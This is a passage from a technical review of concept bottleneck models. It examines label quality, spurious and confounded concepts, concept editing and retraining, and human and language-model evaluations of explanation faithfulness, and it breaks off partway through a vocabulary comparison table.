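All these results depend on particular labellers, most of them small or several years old, and better ones may close part of the gap. On Elements, replacing CLIP with DINOv3 raised the accuracy of the true rule from 0.54 to 0.78. On CelebA, LLaVA's labels agreed with the human ones more often than CLIP's did. Debole and colleagues expect larger models to do better still. But larger models need more computation, and asking one about every concept for each of CUB's 4,800 training images takes more than 500,000 questions.

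However, higher average accuracy may not be enough to make corrections useful. In the robot benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues compared two sources of corrections that were both right about 80% of the time: a simulated expert that was equally reliable on every concept, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was given sharper pictures of the robots than the classifier was. Across the rule's own concepts and the annotator's list with true labels, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, and Gemini's achieved only 11%. With the rule's own concepts alone, Gemini's corrections slightly lowered accuracy. Gemini was no better than chance at labelling knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the two sources' answers about knees, the results reversed.

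*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* instead tries to measure how far each label can be trusted. Like VLG-CBM, it uses Grounding DINO to search the images for concepts proposed by a language model, in this case GPT-3. It keeps detections above a confidence threshold, which it sets with conformal risk control. This statistical technique uses held-out data to keep an average loss below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds for any data distribution, as long as new images come from the same source as the held-out ones.

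The value of the guarantee depends on the three losses it limits. The first compares the image's CLIP-style similarity to the accepted concepts with its similarity to the concepts of other classes. The second measures how well the accepted concepts cover everything GPT-3 proposed for the class, and the third measures how varied they are. None of them uses a human label, and all three fall whenever the method accepts another detection, whether or not the concept is in the picture. To satisfy the limits, the method lowers the confidence threshold until it has accepted enough concepts. The guarantee thus ensures that the accepted list is rich enough by these measures, but it doesn't limit the share of false labels, so a labeller that confidently marked a boat on every lake would pass.

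The gains in accuracy are small. On CUB, the method reached 75.5%, compared with 74.4% for VLG-CBM and 63.4% for LaBo. On the species it recognised worst, it reached 25.0%, compared with 20.0% for VLG-CBM. That improvement came from a separate step, which pastes image patches showing rare concepts into other training pictures. Without that step, the method also scored 20.0%. It had the highest rate of correct predictions whose concepts satisfy all three limits, but it was designed to meet those limits. The paper includes no comparison with human concept labels, so it doesn't show that calibration improves grounding.

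Even perfect labels would not show whether a classifier relies on the concepts, since the CBM with human labels on CelebA still had a leakage score of 0.41. Where the rule from concepts to classes is known, a designer can write the final layer by hand so that it cannot learn to use leaked information. Skirzyński and colleagues did this for Sudoku, using the digits instead of pictures, and flipped up to 30% of the training labels for whole boards. The CBM with the fixed rule lost no accuracy, one with a learned final layer lost about five points, and an ordinary network lost about twenty. This method suits few tasks outside puzzles and paperwork, because most have no rule that anyone can write down.

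## Tests for spurious concepts

A concept can be spurious even if a unit detects it correctly and the final layer uses it as its name suggests. A spurious concept predicts the class in the training data for a reason that fails elsewhere. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model, taking both images and text, that relied heavily on a concept named "wiring" when asked to separate normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The X-rays that scored highest on this concept showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Such wires are a sign that a doctor already suspected an illness, so they would be little help in screening people no doctor has examined.

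### Spurious names and shortcut units

A doctor who reads the concept list can object to a spurious name such as "wiring". Label-free CBM's prompt for things "most commonly seen around" a class makes such names more likely. A concept with a sound name can also depend on a shortcut. If most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water, the unit for "webbed feet" may learn to respond to water, and no one could tell this from the list.

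An experiment with coloured digits by De Felice and colleagues suggests that a spurious feature can distort the scores of other concepts even when its own concept cannot affect the answer. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, but the odd digits were all green in the training images and the even ones were all green in the test images. A language model had removed the link from colour to parity in the researchers' causal model, so the concept "colour" could not affect the answer. The causal model still failed on the test images, as ordinary CBMs did, apparently because the network that computes the concept scores had learned to infer the digit from its colour. When the researchers supplied the true digit, accuracy rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model they tested.

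Deleting every concept that describes the setting from a vocabulary before training can make a shortcut harder to find. If "beach" is in the vocabulary, a model that relies on beaches will probably give it a large weight, which a user can see. If "beach" has been deleted, the same information can leak through the score for "webbed feet".

### Medical images with reversed confounders

Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on a shortcut by changing the data so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) built five such tasks from chest X-rays and five from images of skin lesions. Each task has two classes and one confounder, a property that correlates with the class in training but is not what the classifier should look for. In one X-ray task, all the training images of atelectasis (a collapsed lung) come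 from patients of one sex and all those of effusion (fluid around the lung) come from patients of the other. In the test images, the pairing is reversed.

The other X-ray confounders are the patient's age, race and position, and the dataset the image came from. Position is a realistic shortcut because patients who are too ill to stand are X-rayed lying down. The skin confounders are sex, age, skin colour, body part and hospital.

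A model that recognises only the confounder scores 100% on images that pair it with the disease as in training and 0% on images that reverse the pairing. Guessing scores 50% on both. The test is severe because the training images contain no exceptions to the pairing, so nothing in them indicates whether the model should learn to recognise the disease or the patient's sex. That information must come from another source, such as a concept vocabulary.

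The researchers' model, KnoBo, gets its vocabulary from medical texts:

1. A search program looks up each class name in 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and passes the ten best matches to GPT-4. GPT-4 turns them into yes-or-no questions about the image, such as "Is there lung opacity?", without naming the disease.
2. Each new question becomes a search query in turn, until there are about 200. KnoBo keeps the 150 that its units detect best.
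3. For each question, a smaller language model reads 2,000 radiology reports and labels the accompanying X-rays. These come from a separate collection, so the units never learn from the confounded images. The skin images had no reports, so GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote captions for 56,590 of them.
4. A language model states whether each concept should count for or against each class. Training the final layer then adds a penalty proportional to |tanh(w) − p|, where w is the weight and p is +1 or −1. If p is +1, a weight of 1 costs 0.24 and a weight of −1 costs 1.76.

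The table gives average accuracy by image type. "Ordinary" refers to five other datasets for each type, which the researchers split at random without adding a confounder.

| Model | X-rays: as in training | X-rays: reversed | X-rays: ordinary | Skin: as in training | Skin: reversed | Skin: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned image network | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
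| Linear probe | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% | 91.9% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| Post-hoc CBM with a bypass | 95.2% | 30.6% | 74.7% | 92.2% | 52.0% | 81.7% |
| LaBo | 93.5% | 34.8% | 72.1% | 89.9% | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

On reversed images, KnoBo beats the fine-tuned network by 41.8 points for X-rays and 22.9 for skin lesions. On ordinary images, it trails the best model by only 1.6 points for X-rays, where it still beats the fine-tuned network, and by 6.2 for skin lesions. The researchers attribute the larger gap to the skin captions, which were machine-written and fewer than the X-ray reports. Some of the other models' lead may also come from shortcuts that hold in both the training and the test images.

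KnoBo is more robust than the others, but its 58.8% on reversed X-rays is only a little better than guessing. It did worse than guessing when the confounder was age (38.8%) or position (45.3%), so it must still have been using both. The units may have learned these shortcuts from the radiology reports, since patients too ill to stand probably have more findings in their reports.

### Where the robustness came from

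The medical texts seem to have contributed little. Concepts that GPT-4 wrote without any documents gave an average accuracy of 72.9% across training-style and reversed X-rays, compared with 74.3% for the PubMed list. On skin images, they did slightly better than the PubMed list, 78.4% to 78.3%.

The Post-hoc CBM in the table used the same PubMed concepts as KnoBo and did no better on reversed images than a linear probe without concepts. It took its concept scores from CLIP and also had an ordinary classifier alongside the concepts, through which a shortcut could affect the prediction. KnoBo became much less accurate when Yang, Gandhi and colleagues replaced its trained units with CLIP similarities, so how the units were trained mattered more than which concepts were listed.

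The researchers also fine-tuned an image network on KnoBo's concept labels, then used it to classify images without a bottleneck. This network reached 55.1% on reversed X-rays, close to KnoBo's 58.8%, so most of the gain on X-rays came from the concept labels rather than the bottleneck. The bottleneck made more difference on reversed skin images, where the network reached 59.1% and KnoBo reached 70.5%.

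LaBo's results suggest that confounded data can also distort the choice of concepts. LaBo favours phrases that CLIP matches more strongly with training images of some classes than of others. If all the malignant lesions come from one hospital, a phrase that fits that hospital's photographs will seem to indicate cancer. With hospital as the confounder, LaBo scored 100% on test images that paired hospital and diagnosis as in training. When the pairing was reversed, it scored 8.6% and the linear probe scored 27.1%.

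KnoBo's vocabulary also contains a concept that restates a class. Atelectasis is a class in three of the five confounded X-ray tasks, and one of the PubMed concepts, "Is there lung collapse?", came from a search for "atelectasis". The prompt bans the name of the disease but not its plain-English translation.

### Editing scores and weights

A user who suspects a concept can also edit the model. The smallest edit changes one score for one input. Label-free CBM's ImageNet model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a type of hat, and its score for "a hat" was 2.70. When Oikarinen and colleagues set that score to 0, the model predicted a strainer. The scores are standardised, so 0 is the average score for "a hat" and doesn't mean that the image has no hat.

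Changing a weight affects every image. Oikarinen and colleagues looked for mistakes in which the concept scores seemed right but the final layer still chose the wrong class. For example, the model took a hamper for a shopping basket. "Made of rope or string" was among its five highest-scoring concepts, and hampers are more often woven, so the researchers raised that concept's weight for hampers and lowered it for shopping baskets by the same amount, Δw. If the wrong class leads by Δa, the concept's score is s, and the right class should win by a margin b, then

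Δw = (Δa + b) / (2s).

With a lead of 1.0, a score of 2.5 and a margin of 0.5, for instance, each weight changes by 0.3.

The researchers made five such edits, which changed ten of the final layer's 4.5 million weights. The edits corrected 38 predictions and broke 17, raising accuracy on the validation images from 71.98% to 72.02%. The net gain of 21 correct predictions is tiny for ImageNet, but it is 4.2% of the 500 validation images in the ten affected classes. The researchers chose these edits because they helped, so the gain might be smaller on new images.

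Sun and colleagues deleted the concept "Overpriced" from CB-LLM's classifier for Yelp reviews because people in different places disagree about what is expensive. One review complained about the price of great lobster tails. Without "Overpriced", the concepts "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" determined its prediction, which changed from negative to positive. The prediction changed in the same way for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model classified 2,162 of them (79%) as clearly describing something as overpriced.

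That check is useful because it depends on the reviews and not on the classifier's scores, but it needs a baseline. If the same language model also found "overpriced" in most of the negative reviews that did not flip, the 79% figure would show only that the flipped reviews were negative. The deletion probably also made the classifier less accurate, since it had classified 98% of the reviews correctly. The researchers wanted the model to judge quality instead of price, so lower accuracy was not a failure by their standard.

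### What an edit proves

The final layer doesn't use the concepts' names. If the unit for "a hat" had been named "invoice", setting it to 0 would still have changed the prediction from "poke bonnet" to "strainer". Such an edit therefore shows that the prediction depends on the score, but not that the score measures the concept it is named after.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a classifier that reads a caption of the image. For the 20 classes with the most errors, the researchers added the top concept of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers and from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100, which the paper presents as evidence of faithfulness. But choosing the concept requires knowing the right answer, so adding it gives the classifier a strong hint. The gain shows that the classifier responds to the added phrase, but not whether the original captions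 described the images correctly.

Testing a concept's meaning requires editing the input, or editing the model and checking the effects on new data. The 38 corrected ImageNet predictions are weak evidence from model edits. They suggest that the edited units respond to something the correct classes share, though it might not be rope or string. A stronger test would compare each edit with an edit of the same size to another high-scoring concept that has no sensible connection to the class.

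*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) argues for editing the input because an edit inside the model relies on the same parameters as the explanation it is supposed to test. Its method uses a separate generator to edit the video, so researchers can test independently trained detectors on the same edited videos. The paper also notes that simply removing content may leave an input unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail because the input is unfamiliar, not because the missing content was important.

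*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) uses input edits to test models that explain their answers in words. An image editor alters one concept from the explanation and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, and the model answers the question again. The concept scores 1 only if a language model judges that the new answer fits the change and that the new explanation reflects it. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) adds a check on the editor, which may change more than it should. A detector and a segmentation model outline the region to edit, such as seagulls that the editor replaces with pigeons. The edit counts only if enough changes inside the outline and little changes outside it.

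The same test would also work on a CBM. Suppose a photo of a cardinal is edited to turn its red head brown. If the "red head" score hardly changes, it is responding to something else. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and its weight for the cardinal class is 3, the total for that class should fall by 2.4. If the total falls by 4, the other 1.6 came through other concepts that also carried information about the head.

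### Deleting concepts and retraining

Deleting a spurious concept doesn't always help. Volunteers who deleted concepts from Post-hoc CBMs raised the models' accuracy on skewed data, but *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports a similar experiment with the opposite result. Most training photographs of beds also showed cats, while those in the test set showed dogs. After the researchers set the "cat" concept to zero, a linear CBM's accuracy on beds fell to 0.0. The paper concludes that the model had relied entirely on cats. But the model may have kept weaker evidence for beds that wasn't enough to outscore the other classes.

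Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, identify two reasons why deletion fails. The model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concept that it can't work without it, or the remaining concepts may carry the same information. They tested Post-hoc CBM and PIP-Net, whose concepts are image patches instead of words. One of their datasets was Waterbirds, in which the background (water or land) usually matches the type of bird.

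In the Post-hoc CBM, the concepts with the largest weights for landbirds initially included "forest" and "tree". When the researchers deleted the background concepts and retrained the final layer on the same data, "bamboo" replaced them. For waterbirds, "water" replaced concepts such as "harbor" and "lake". A sparse layer makes these substitutions hard to prevent. The model used only about 10 to 30 of several hundred concepts, and users reviewed only those. The substitutes had zero weight before the deletion, so users did not see them until the layer was retrained.

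Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to correct the training data. Their scores show which images contain the unwanted background. The program then makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks the link between background and bird, and trains a classifier to tell the copy from the original. If the classifier gives an image a probability η of coming from the shuffled copy, the image gets the weight

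u = η / (1 − η).

Suppose there are 50 waterbirds, 45 of them on water, and 50 landbirds, 45 of them on land. Shuffling would leave about 25 images in each of the four combinations. A waterbird on water gets a weight of 25/45 = 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 25/5 = 5. Each combination has the same total weight, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

A few images with large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters images with low weights. For example, it may blend a picture of bamboo into a photo of a waterbird on water and keep the label "waterbird". It then retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

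The table shows the Post-hoc CBM's accuracy on its worst group, such as waterbirds on land. Six graduate students chose the concepts to delete in the first two columns, and GPT-3.5 chose them in the other two, based on the concepts' names. The MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the shortcut. The CelebA task is to recognise blonde hair, with gender as the shortcut.

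| Method | Waterbirds, students | MetaShift, students | Waterbirds, GPT-3.5 | CelebA, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 84.5% | 25.8% | 8.7% |
| Deletion only | 13.9% | 73.9% | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% | 38.0% | 22.2% |
| Deletion and reweighting | 55.6% | 87.3% | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| CBDebug | 51.9% | 89.3% | 58.3% | 51.3% |

Deletion alone lowered worst-group accuracy in every column. Most of CBDebug's gain came from reweighting, which did better on its own than the full method on Waterbirds and CelebA. The results also varied widely, and CBDebug's 51.9% has a standard deviation of 16.2 points. On CelebA, its average accuracy over all images fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

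The spurious concepts in these experiments were fairly easy to find because Enouen and Galhotra had deliberately put background names in the list. Even so, the students often disagreed about which ones to delete, with average agreement of 51% on Waterbirds and 45% on MetaShift. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) proposes a way to find suspect concepts without relying on their names. The method examines how a concept's score changes when a small training step corrects a mistake. If the model misses waterbirds on land because it relies on water, correcting those misses will tend to raise the "water" score, and correcting landbirds that it took for waterbirds will lower it. The scores of concepts that describe the bird itself change more evenly. Suppressing the concepts found this way substantially improved accuracy on the worst-performing groups in Waterbirds and CelebA.

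CBDebug retrains only the final layer of a Post-hoc CBM, so it cannot repair a unit whose name is appropriate but which has learned a shortcut. After retraining, the most important concepts for waterbirds were all parts of a bird, including "duck-like body" and "orange nape". If the "duck-like body" unit partly responds to water, the shortcut remains even though the list names only bird parts. For PIP-Net, CBDebug retrains the whole model, including the part that detects the concepts. Accuracy on the worst-performing Waterbirds group rose from 71.9% to 79.4%, compared with 74.4% for deletion alone.

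## Judgements by people and by language models

Anyone can look at a photo of a bird next to the words "red head" and say whether they match. Several papers therefore support their concept vocabularies with ratings, which came from people at first and now also come from language models. The value of a rating depends on the question. Suppose a model identifies a bird as a cardinal and gives "red head" as the reason. Researchers can ask a judge:

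- Do cardinals have red heads?
- Does this photo show a red head?
- Is "red head" a convincing reason for the prediction?
- Does the explanation help you predict what the model will do with other photos, or make better decisions yourself?

If cardinals have red heads, that is only weak evidence of relevance, because a concept can be true of a class without distinguishing it from others. A red head visible in the photo is evidence of grounding. A judge who finds the reason convincing still can't tell whether the model used it. Only the last question bears on reliance and can expose a false explanation. If the model relied on a feeder in the background, someone who believes "red head" will mispredict the model's output on other photos.

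### Phrases and photographs in LaBo

Yang and colleagues had crowd workers judge LaBo's phrases on 11 datasets. For each dataset they sampled 20 classes and took the five phrases with the largest weights for each class. A worker saw one phrase and 12 images and selected the images that the phrase described. Two of the 12 were controls from other classes.

For factuality, the other ten images showed the class that the phrase was meant to describe. For groundability, they were the ten images that CLIP matched best with the phrase. Each score is the share of these ten images that workers selected. Three workers judged each phrase, out of 477 in total, and the average agreement between pairs of workers was 69.8%. The researchers discarded 18% of the answers because the worker had selected a control.

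| Model | Factuality | Groundability |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 24.0% | 14.1% |
| Phrases drawn at random from GPT-3's candidates | 22.8% | 22.5% |
| Weights that start at random instead of favouring GPT-3's pairings | 14.1% | 20.2% |

Groundability is low: workers thought a LaBo phrase fitted only one or two of the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for it. LaBo's concept scores are CLIP similarities, so this is direct evidence of poor grounding. Phrases drawn at random had higher groundability on nine of the ten datasets other than ImageNet. Yang and colleagues suggest that their selection favours specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match. The selection may also favour phrases that CLIP matches for the wrong reason, as LaBo's results on the confounded skin images suggested.

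The factuality figure is harder to interpret because the task combined two questions, whether a phrase is true of a class and whether it is visible in the class's photos. A phrase about the arctic tern's breeding range, for example, can be true but not visible. Poor image quality also lowered the scores. Workers marked "blue nose and tail" as non-visual on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. Across all datasets, they found 8.0% of LaBo's phrases nonsensical and did not know the vocabulary in another 10.2%.

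On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues also built vocabularies from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and from Wikipedia sentences, using the same extraction and selection steps. Workers rated GPT-3's phrases significantly higher on both measures and found fewer of them invalid. But neither WordNet nor Wikipedia was written to describe photographs, so the ratings don't show how GPT-3 compares with someone trying to list visible features.

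### Do units match their names?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the names of all 4,505 units in their ImageNet model. For each unit, three crowd workers saw the ten validation images that activated it most and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the unit's name described the images. For comparison, other workers rated the 2,048 units of the ordinary network the model was built on. A program had named those units after the phrases that best matched their activity.

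The concept units averaged 3.91 and the ordinary units 3.65. Workers agreed or strongly agreed with the name in 76.4% of ratings for the concept units and 65.2% for the ordinary ones. Four of the researchers then rated 100 units each from both models without knowing which model a unit came from. Their averages were lower, at 3.66 and 3.30, but they also rated the concept units higher.

The gap is statistically reliable but small, considering that Label-free CBM trains each unit to match its name and discards the units that match worst. The comparison included no deliberately wrong names, so it is unclear how low a bad match would have scored. Showing only the top ten images also hides some errors. A unit named "red head" that actually detects cardinals would pass, since all its top images would show red heads. The rating would be more informative if it also covered images with middling scores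 and images of other red-headed species.

Sun and colleagues asked the same kind of question about CB-LLM's text classifiers. Three workers rated, from 1 to 5, how well each concept matched the texts that most activated its unit. The baseline was a concept model modelled on earlier text systems, with labels from Llama 3 8B for only 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | CB-LLM | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
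| SST2 (film reviews) | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| AG News (news stories) | 4.53 | 2.73 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 4.13 | 2.13 |
| Average | 4.12 | 2.75 |

CB-LLM is rated well above the baseline on three datasets and level with it on the fourth. The sample was probably small, because every dataset average in the table is a multiple of 1/15, as five units with three ratings each would produce. The baseline also had far less training data than CB-LLM, which learned from up to 560,000 texts, so the ratings may reflect the amount of data as much as the method.

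### Which explanation is more convincing?

Both papers also asked workers to compare explanations of single predictions. Oikarinen and colleagues chose 350 ImageNet photos that four models all classified correctly. For each comparison, workers saw two lists of the five concepts that contributed most to each model's prediction, without the sizes of the contributions, and chose the more reasonable list. With three baselines and three workers per pair, this made 3,150 comparisons.

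Workers preferred Label-free CBM's list in 64.2% of the comparisons with the ordinary network and 65.2% of those with a sparse version of it. Some workers contradicted themselves, for example by calling two lists equally reasonable and then explaining why one was better. Without those workers' answers, the figures rose to 74.4% and 78.8%. The most common reason for a preference, given about 80% of the time, was that the list was more relevant to the image.

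The third baseline was Label-free CBM itself with a dense final layer. Workers had hardly any preference between the sparse and dense models' lists of concepts, although the sparse model's list explains much more of its decision. The top five concepts often account for 60% to 70% of a sparse model's decision, but only a few per cent of a dense model's. Workers saw only the concepts' names, so they could not have seen this difference. Oikarinen and colleagues had expected sparsity to help, and they point out that their question did not take the difference into account.

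In Sun and colleagues' version of this task, workers preferred CB-LLM's explanations to the baseline's more often than the reverse. A preferred explanation can still include irrelevant concepts, such as "engaging podcasts" for a restaurant review, because it only has to be better than the alternative.

### A panel of models as the judge

Human ratings are slow to collect, and each paper has used its own questions and baselines. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) built a common benchmark in which language models that accept images do the rating. They first collected human judgements to check the models' ratings against.

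One study compared Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite in pairs on 100 images from each of three datasets (CUB, ImageNet and Places365), which made 900 comparisons. Three participants judged each comparison, and most of the participants were students. They saw the image, its true class, both predictions, and the top five concepts behind each prediction. They could prefer either explanation or call the two equally good or equally bad.

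The three people judging each comparison often disagreed. If both kinds of tie count as one answer, all three agreed in only 31.4% of comparisons, two of the three agreed in 56.4%, and there was no majority in 12.1%.

The panel consists of five small open-weight models from the InternVL, Qwen and Gemma families. Each scores one explanation at a time from 1 to 9. The five scores are added and rescaled:

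q = (sum − 5) / 40.

For example, scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 6 add up to 32 and give q = 0.675. Karadag and colleagues had also tried showing the models two explanations at once, as they did with people. Swapping the order of the explanations changed the answer in 17.2% to 33.2% of comparisons, depending on the model.

| Human judgements included | Panel's agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences | 70.7% | 50.0% |
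| Clear preferences, unanimous | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Preferences and ties | 56.9% | 34.9% |
| Preferences and ties, unanimous | 75.6% | 34.9% |

The panel agrees with people well above chance, and more often when people agree with one another. Its agreement with unanimous human preferences was lower for birds (66.7%) than for the other two datasets (88.9%).

Using five models may help less than it seems. The best single model reached 63.3% on clear preferences, compared with the panel's 70.7%, but with ties included it reached 57.5%, slightly more than the panel. A model that gives two explanations the same score is counted as wrong whenever people preferred one of them. Summing five scores produces fewer ties, which may explain part of the panel's lead on clear preferences. Karadag and colleagues also chose this panel from 21 scoring methods using the same human judgements, so 70.7% is probably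 a little too high.

### How current models rank

The benchmark then scored five systems. Two of them, Caption Bottleneck Models and V2C-CBM (2025), were not in the human study. Each cell gives the panel's score, then the system's accuracy.

| System | CUB | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption Bottleneck Models | 0.709 / 76.9% | 0.737 / 75.1% | – |
| VLG-CBM | 0.590 / 75.8% | 0.553 / 73.2% | 0.582 / 41.9% |
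| CBM-Suite | 0.491 / 86.7% | 0.550 / 81.6% | 0.605 / 54.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 0.486 / 74.3% | 0.500 / 72.0% | 0.596 / 43.7% |
| V2C-CBM | 0.309 / 83.0% | 0.371 / 84.1% | – |

The ranking clearly differs from a ranking by accuracy. V2C-CBM is the most accurate system on ImageNet but has the lowest score for its explanations. Some other score differences are too small to mean much. On CUB, CBM-Suite leads Label-free CBM by 0.005, which is a fifth of a point on the panel's summed scale of 5 to 45, averaged over 100 images.

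The first-place ranking of Caption Bottleneck Models calls for some caution. The system's concepts come from a caption of the image, so they are likely to describe what the judges see, whether or not those concepts drove the prediction. Nobody compared the panel's judgements of this system's explanations with human judgements. Three of the five researchers behind CBX-Bench also worked on Caption Bottleneck Models.

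### What agreement with people can settle

The panel's instructions list faithfulness among the criteria, but define it with the question "Do weights reflect plausible discriminative importance?" A judge can assess plausibility from the image and the list, but not whether the weighted units detect the concepts they are named after.

Suppose two models classify the same photo as a cardinal and show the same five concepts with the same weights, but the "red head" unit detects red heads in one model and feeders in the other. A person or a language model judging the two explanations would give them the same score because they look identical. Over many photos the ratings would start to differ, because the faulty unit would sometimes activate for a blue jay at a feeder. Ratings can therefore detect bad grounding when it produces visible mistakes, but they can't detect leakage. Karadag and colleagues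 acknowledge that a top rank does not prove that an explanation is fully faithful.

A language model used as a judge may also share the errors of the model that wrote the concepts. If both have learned that a species has a white throat when it doesn't, the judge will approve a false concept. The panel's agreement with people is some evidence against this, since a judge with idiosyncratic preferences would agree with them less, but this evidence is limited for two reasons.

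Most of the explanations in the human study used concepts written by language models. If the panel generally favoured such phrases, it would score both sides of a comparison higher, and its preferences would not change. This bias would matter if someone used the panel to compare a language model's vocabulary with an expert's, and the human study gives little assurance that the panel would be reliable in that case.

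People can also make the same mistakes as the models. The participants were students, not ornithologists, and both they and the panel knew the true class. Someone who reads "Savannah sparrow" and "striped chest" may accept the concept because it sounds right for the species, without finding stripes in the photo. If the panel did the same, their agreement would show only that both relied on the name.

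### Predicting what a classifier will do

In a stricter test, the judge predicts the classifier's output from the explanation, so a false explanation can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose a classifier assigns professions to short biographies and labels hospital workers as nurses whenever the text says "she", but its explanation is "patient care". A judge who believes this explanation will predict "nurse" for a man who cares for patients on a ward, while the classifier will output "physician". The ability to predict a model's output in this way is called simulatability.

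Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, automated the test by letting a language model take the place of the human user. It works in three phases:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. It sees example texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each one.
3. It predicts the classifier's output for new texts, without explanations, since these could give away the answer.

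The score is the share of guesses that match the classifier's output, even when that output is wrong. GPT-4o-mini completed 24,560 experimental settings for about $7, which would be infeasible with human participants.

Poché and colleagues studied ordinary text classifiers rather than CBMs, using several mathematical methods to find concepts in the classifiers' internal vectors. The best method beat having no explanation in 65% of comparisons. The worst did so in only 44%, so its explanations tended to mislead.

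The experiments also compared two ways of naming a concept. One lists the five words that activate the concept most. In the other, OpenAI's model o1 proposes labels with example sentences, and each concept gets the label whose sentences activate it most. The word lists ranked higher overall, and with each of the three language models that stood in for the user. On film reviews from IMDB, o1's labels ranked lower than giving no explanation. Users can evidently learn less about a classifier from a language model's labels than from five words taken from the data.

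When the prompt included the real class names, explanations made no significant difference, apparently because GPT-4o-mini used its own knowledge to classify the texts. Explanations helped clearly only after the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0". But if an explanation links Class_0 to "surgery" and "scalpel", the language model can infer that Class_0 means surgeons and again classify the texts itself. Some of the gain may therefore show that the concepts identify the class, not that they describe how the classifier decides. Testing only on texts that the classifier gets wrong would better separate these two effects.

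Poché and colleagues also say there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order. The same procedure could test a CBM with a proposed vocabulary, and comparing the result with that of a control vocabulary would show how much the names contribute.

### Making better decisions

People may also want a model's help with a decision, whether or not they can predict its output. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested such help in two studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Each person received one of four levels of support and judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. The main measure of usefulness was the share of correct answers.

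| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's prediction | 81% | 79% |
| The prediction and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The prediction and concepts that users could switch on or off | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of support helped, with no significant differences between them. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support. They did not do significantly better than people who saw the prediction alone, so this study does not establish that concepts help the average user more than the prediction alone does.

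The benefit was clearest on emails that the model got wrong. People who saw fixed concepts judged about 68% of these emails correctly, while people who saw only the prediction judged 55% correctly. A good explanation should help people in this way, but the difference may also have come from the instructions. Only the concept groups' instructions described each feature and which kind of email it indicated. Such a guide to fraudulent emails could help people resist a wrong prediction even if the model didn't use the features.

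The option to change concepts helped some people with sparrows. Participants changed 33% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly and only 5% of those it had right, so they could tell the difference. About a third of the group never changed any. Without them, the group's accuracy rose to 86%, just significantly above the 79% of people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.049). But people who use an optional tool may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out the inactive participants did not bring a comparable improvement with emails. It still raised the odds of a correct answer, relative to people without support, from 1.65 to 2.04.

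Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people interact with them. The concepts in their models were unusually easy to recognise, at least in the bird images. Each model had six concepts, chosen from existing dataset annotations rather than newly proposed by a language model. The researchers picked sparrow photos that showed all six features and checked the labels by hand. They trained the final layer on the datasets' concept labels, which limits leakage.

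A vocabulary with thousands of phrases, some describing things no photo can show, would be a much harder test. An exploratory analysis of the sparrow study suggests one problem such a vocabulary could cause. Among people who saw fixed concepts, those who encountered more detection errors tended to reject correct predictions more often. The trend was weak and did not appear among people who could correct the concepts themselves. No photo had more than two errors among its six concepts.

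## Comparisons with vocabularies from other sources

Concept names can also come from a knowledge graph, written descriptions of the images, or patterns that a trained classifier has learned. Comparing these sources fairly with a language model's list requires the same task and equally sparse explanations, because a long enough list gives high accuracy almost regardless of its content.

### GPT-3 and ConceptNet

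In an early comparison of this kind, Oikarinen and colleagues built Label-free CBMs from ConceptNet terms, using the same filters and the same 25 to 35 weights per class as for GPT-3's concepts. ConceptNet works best with common single words, so they split longer class names and looked up each part. For "great white shark", they collected the terms linked to "great", "white" and "shark".

| Vocabulary | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
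|---|---|---|---|---|---|
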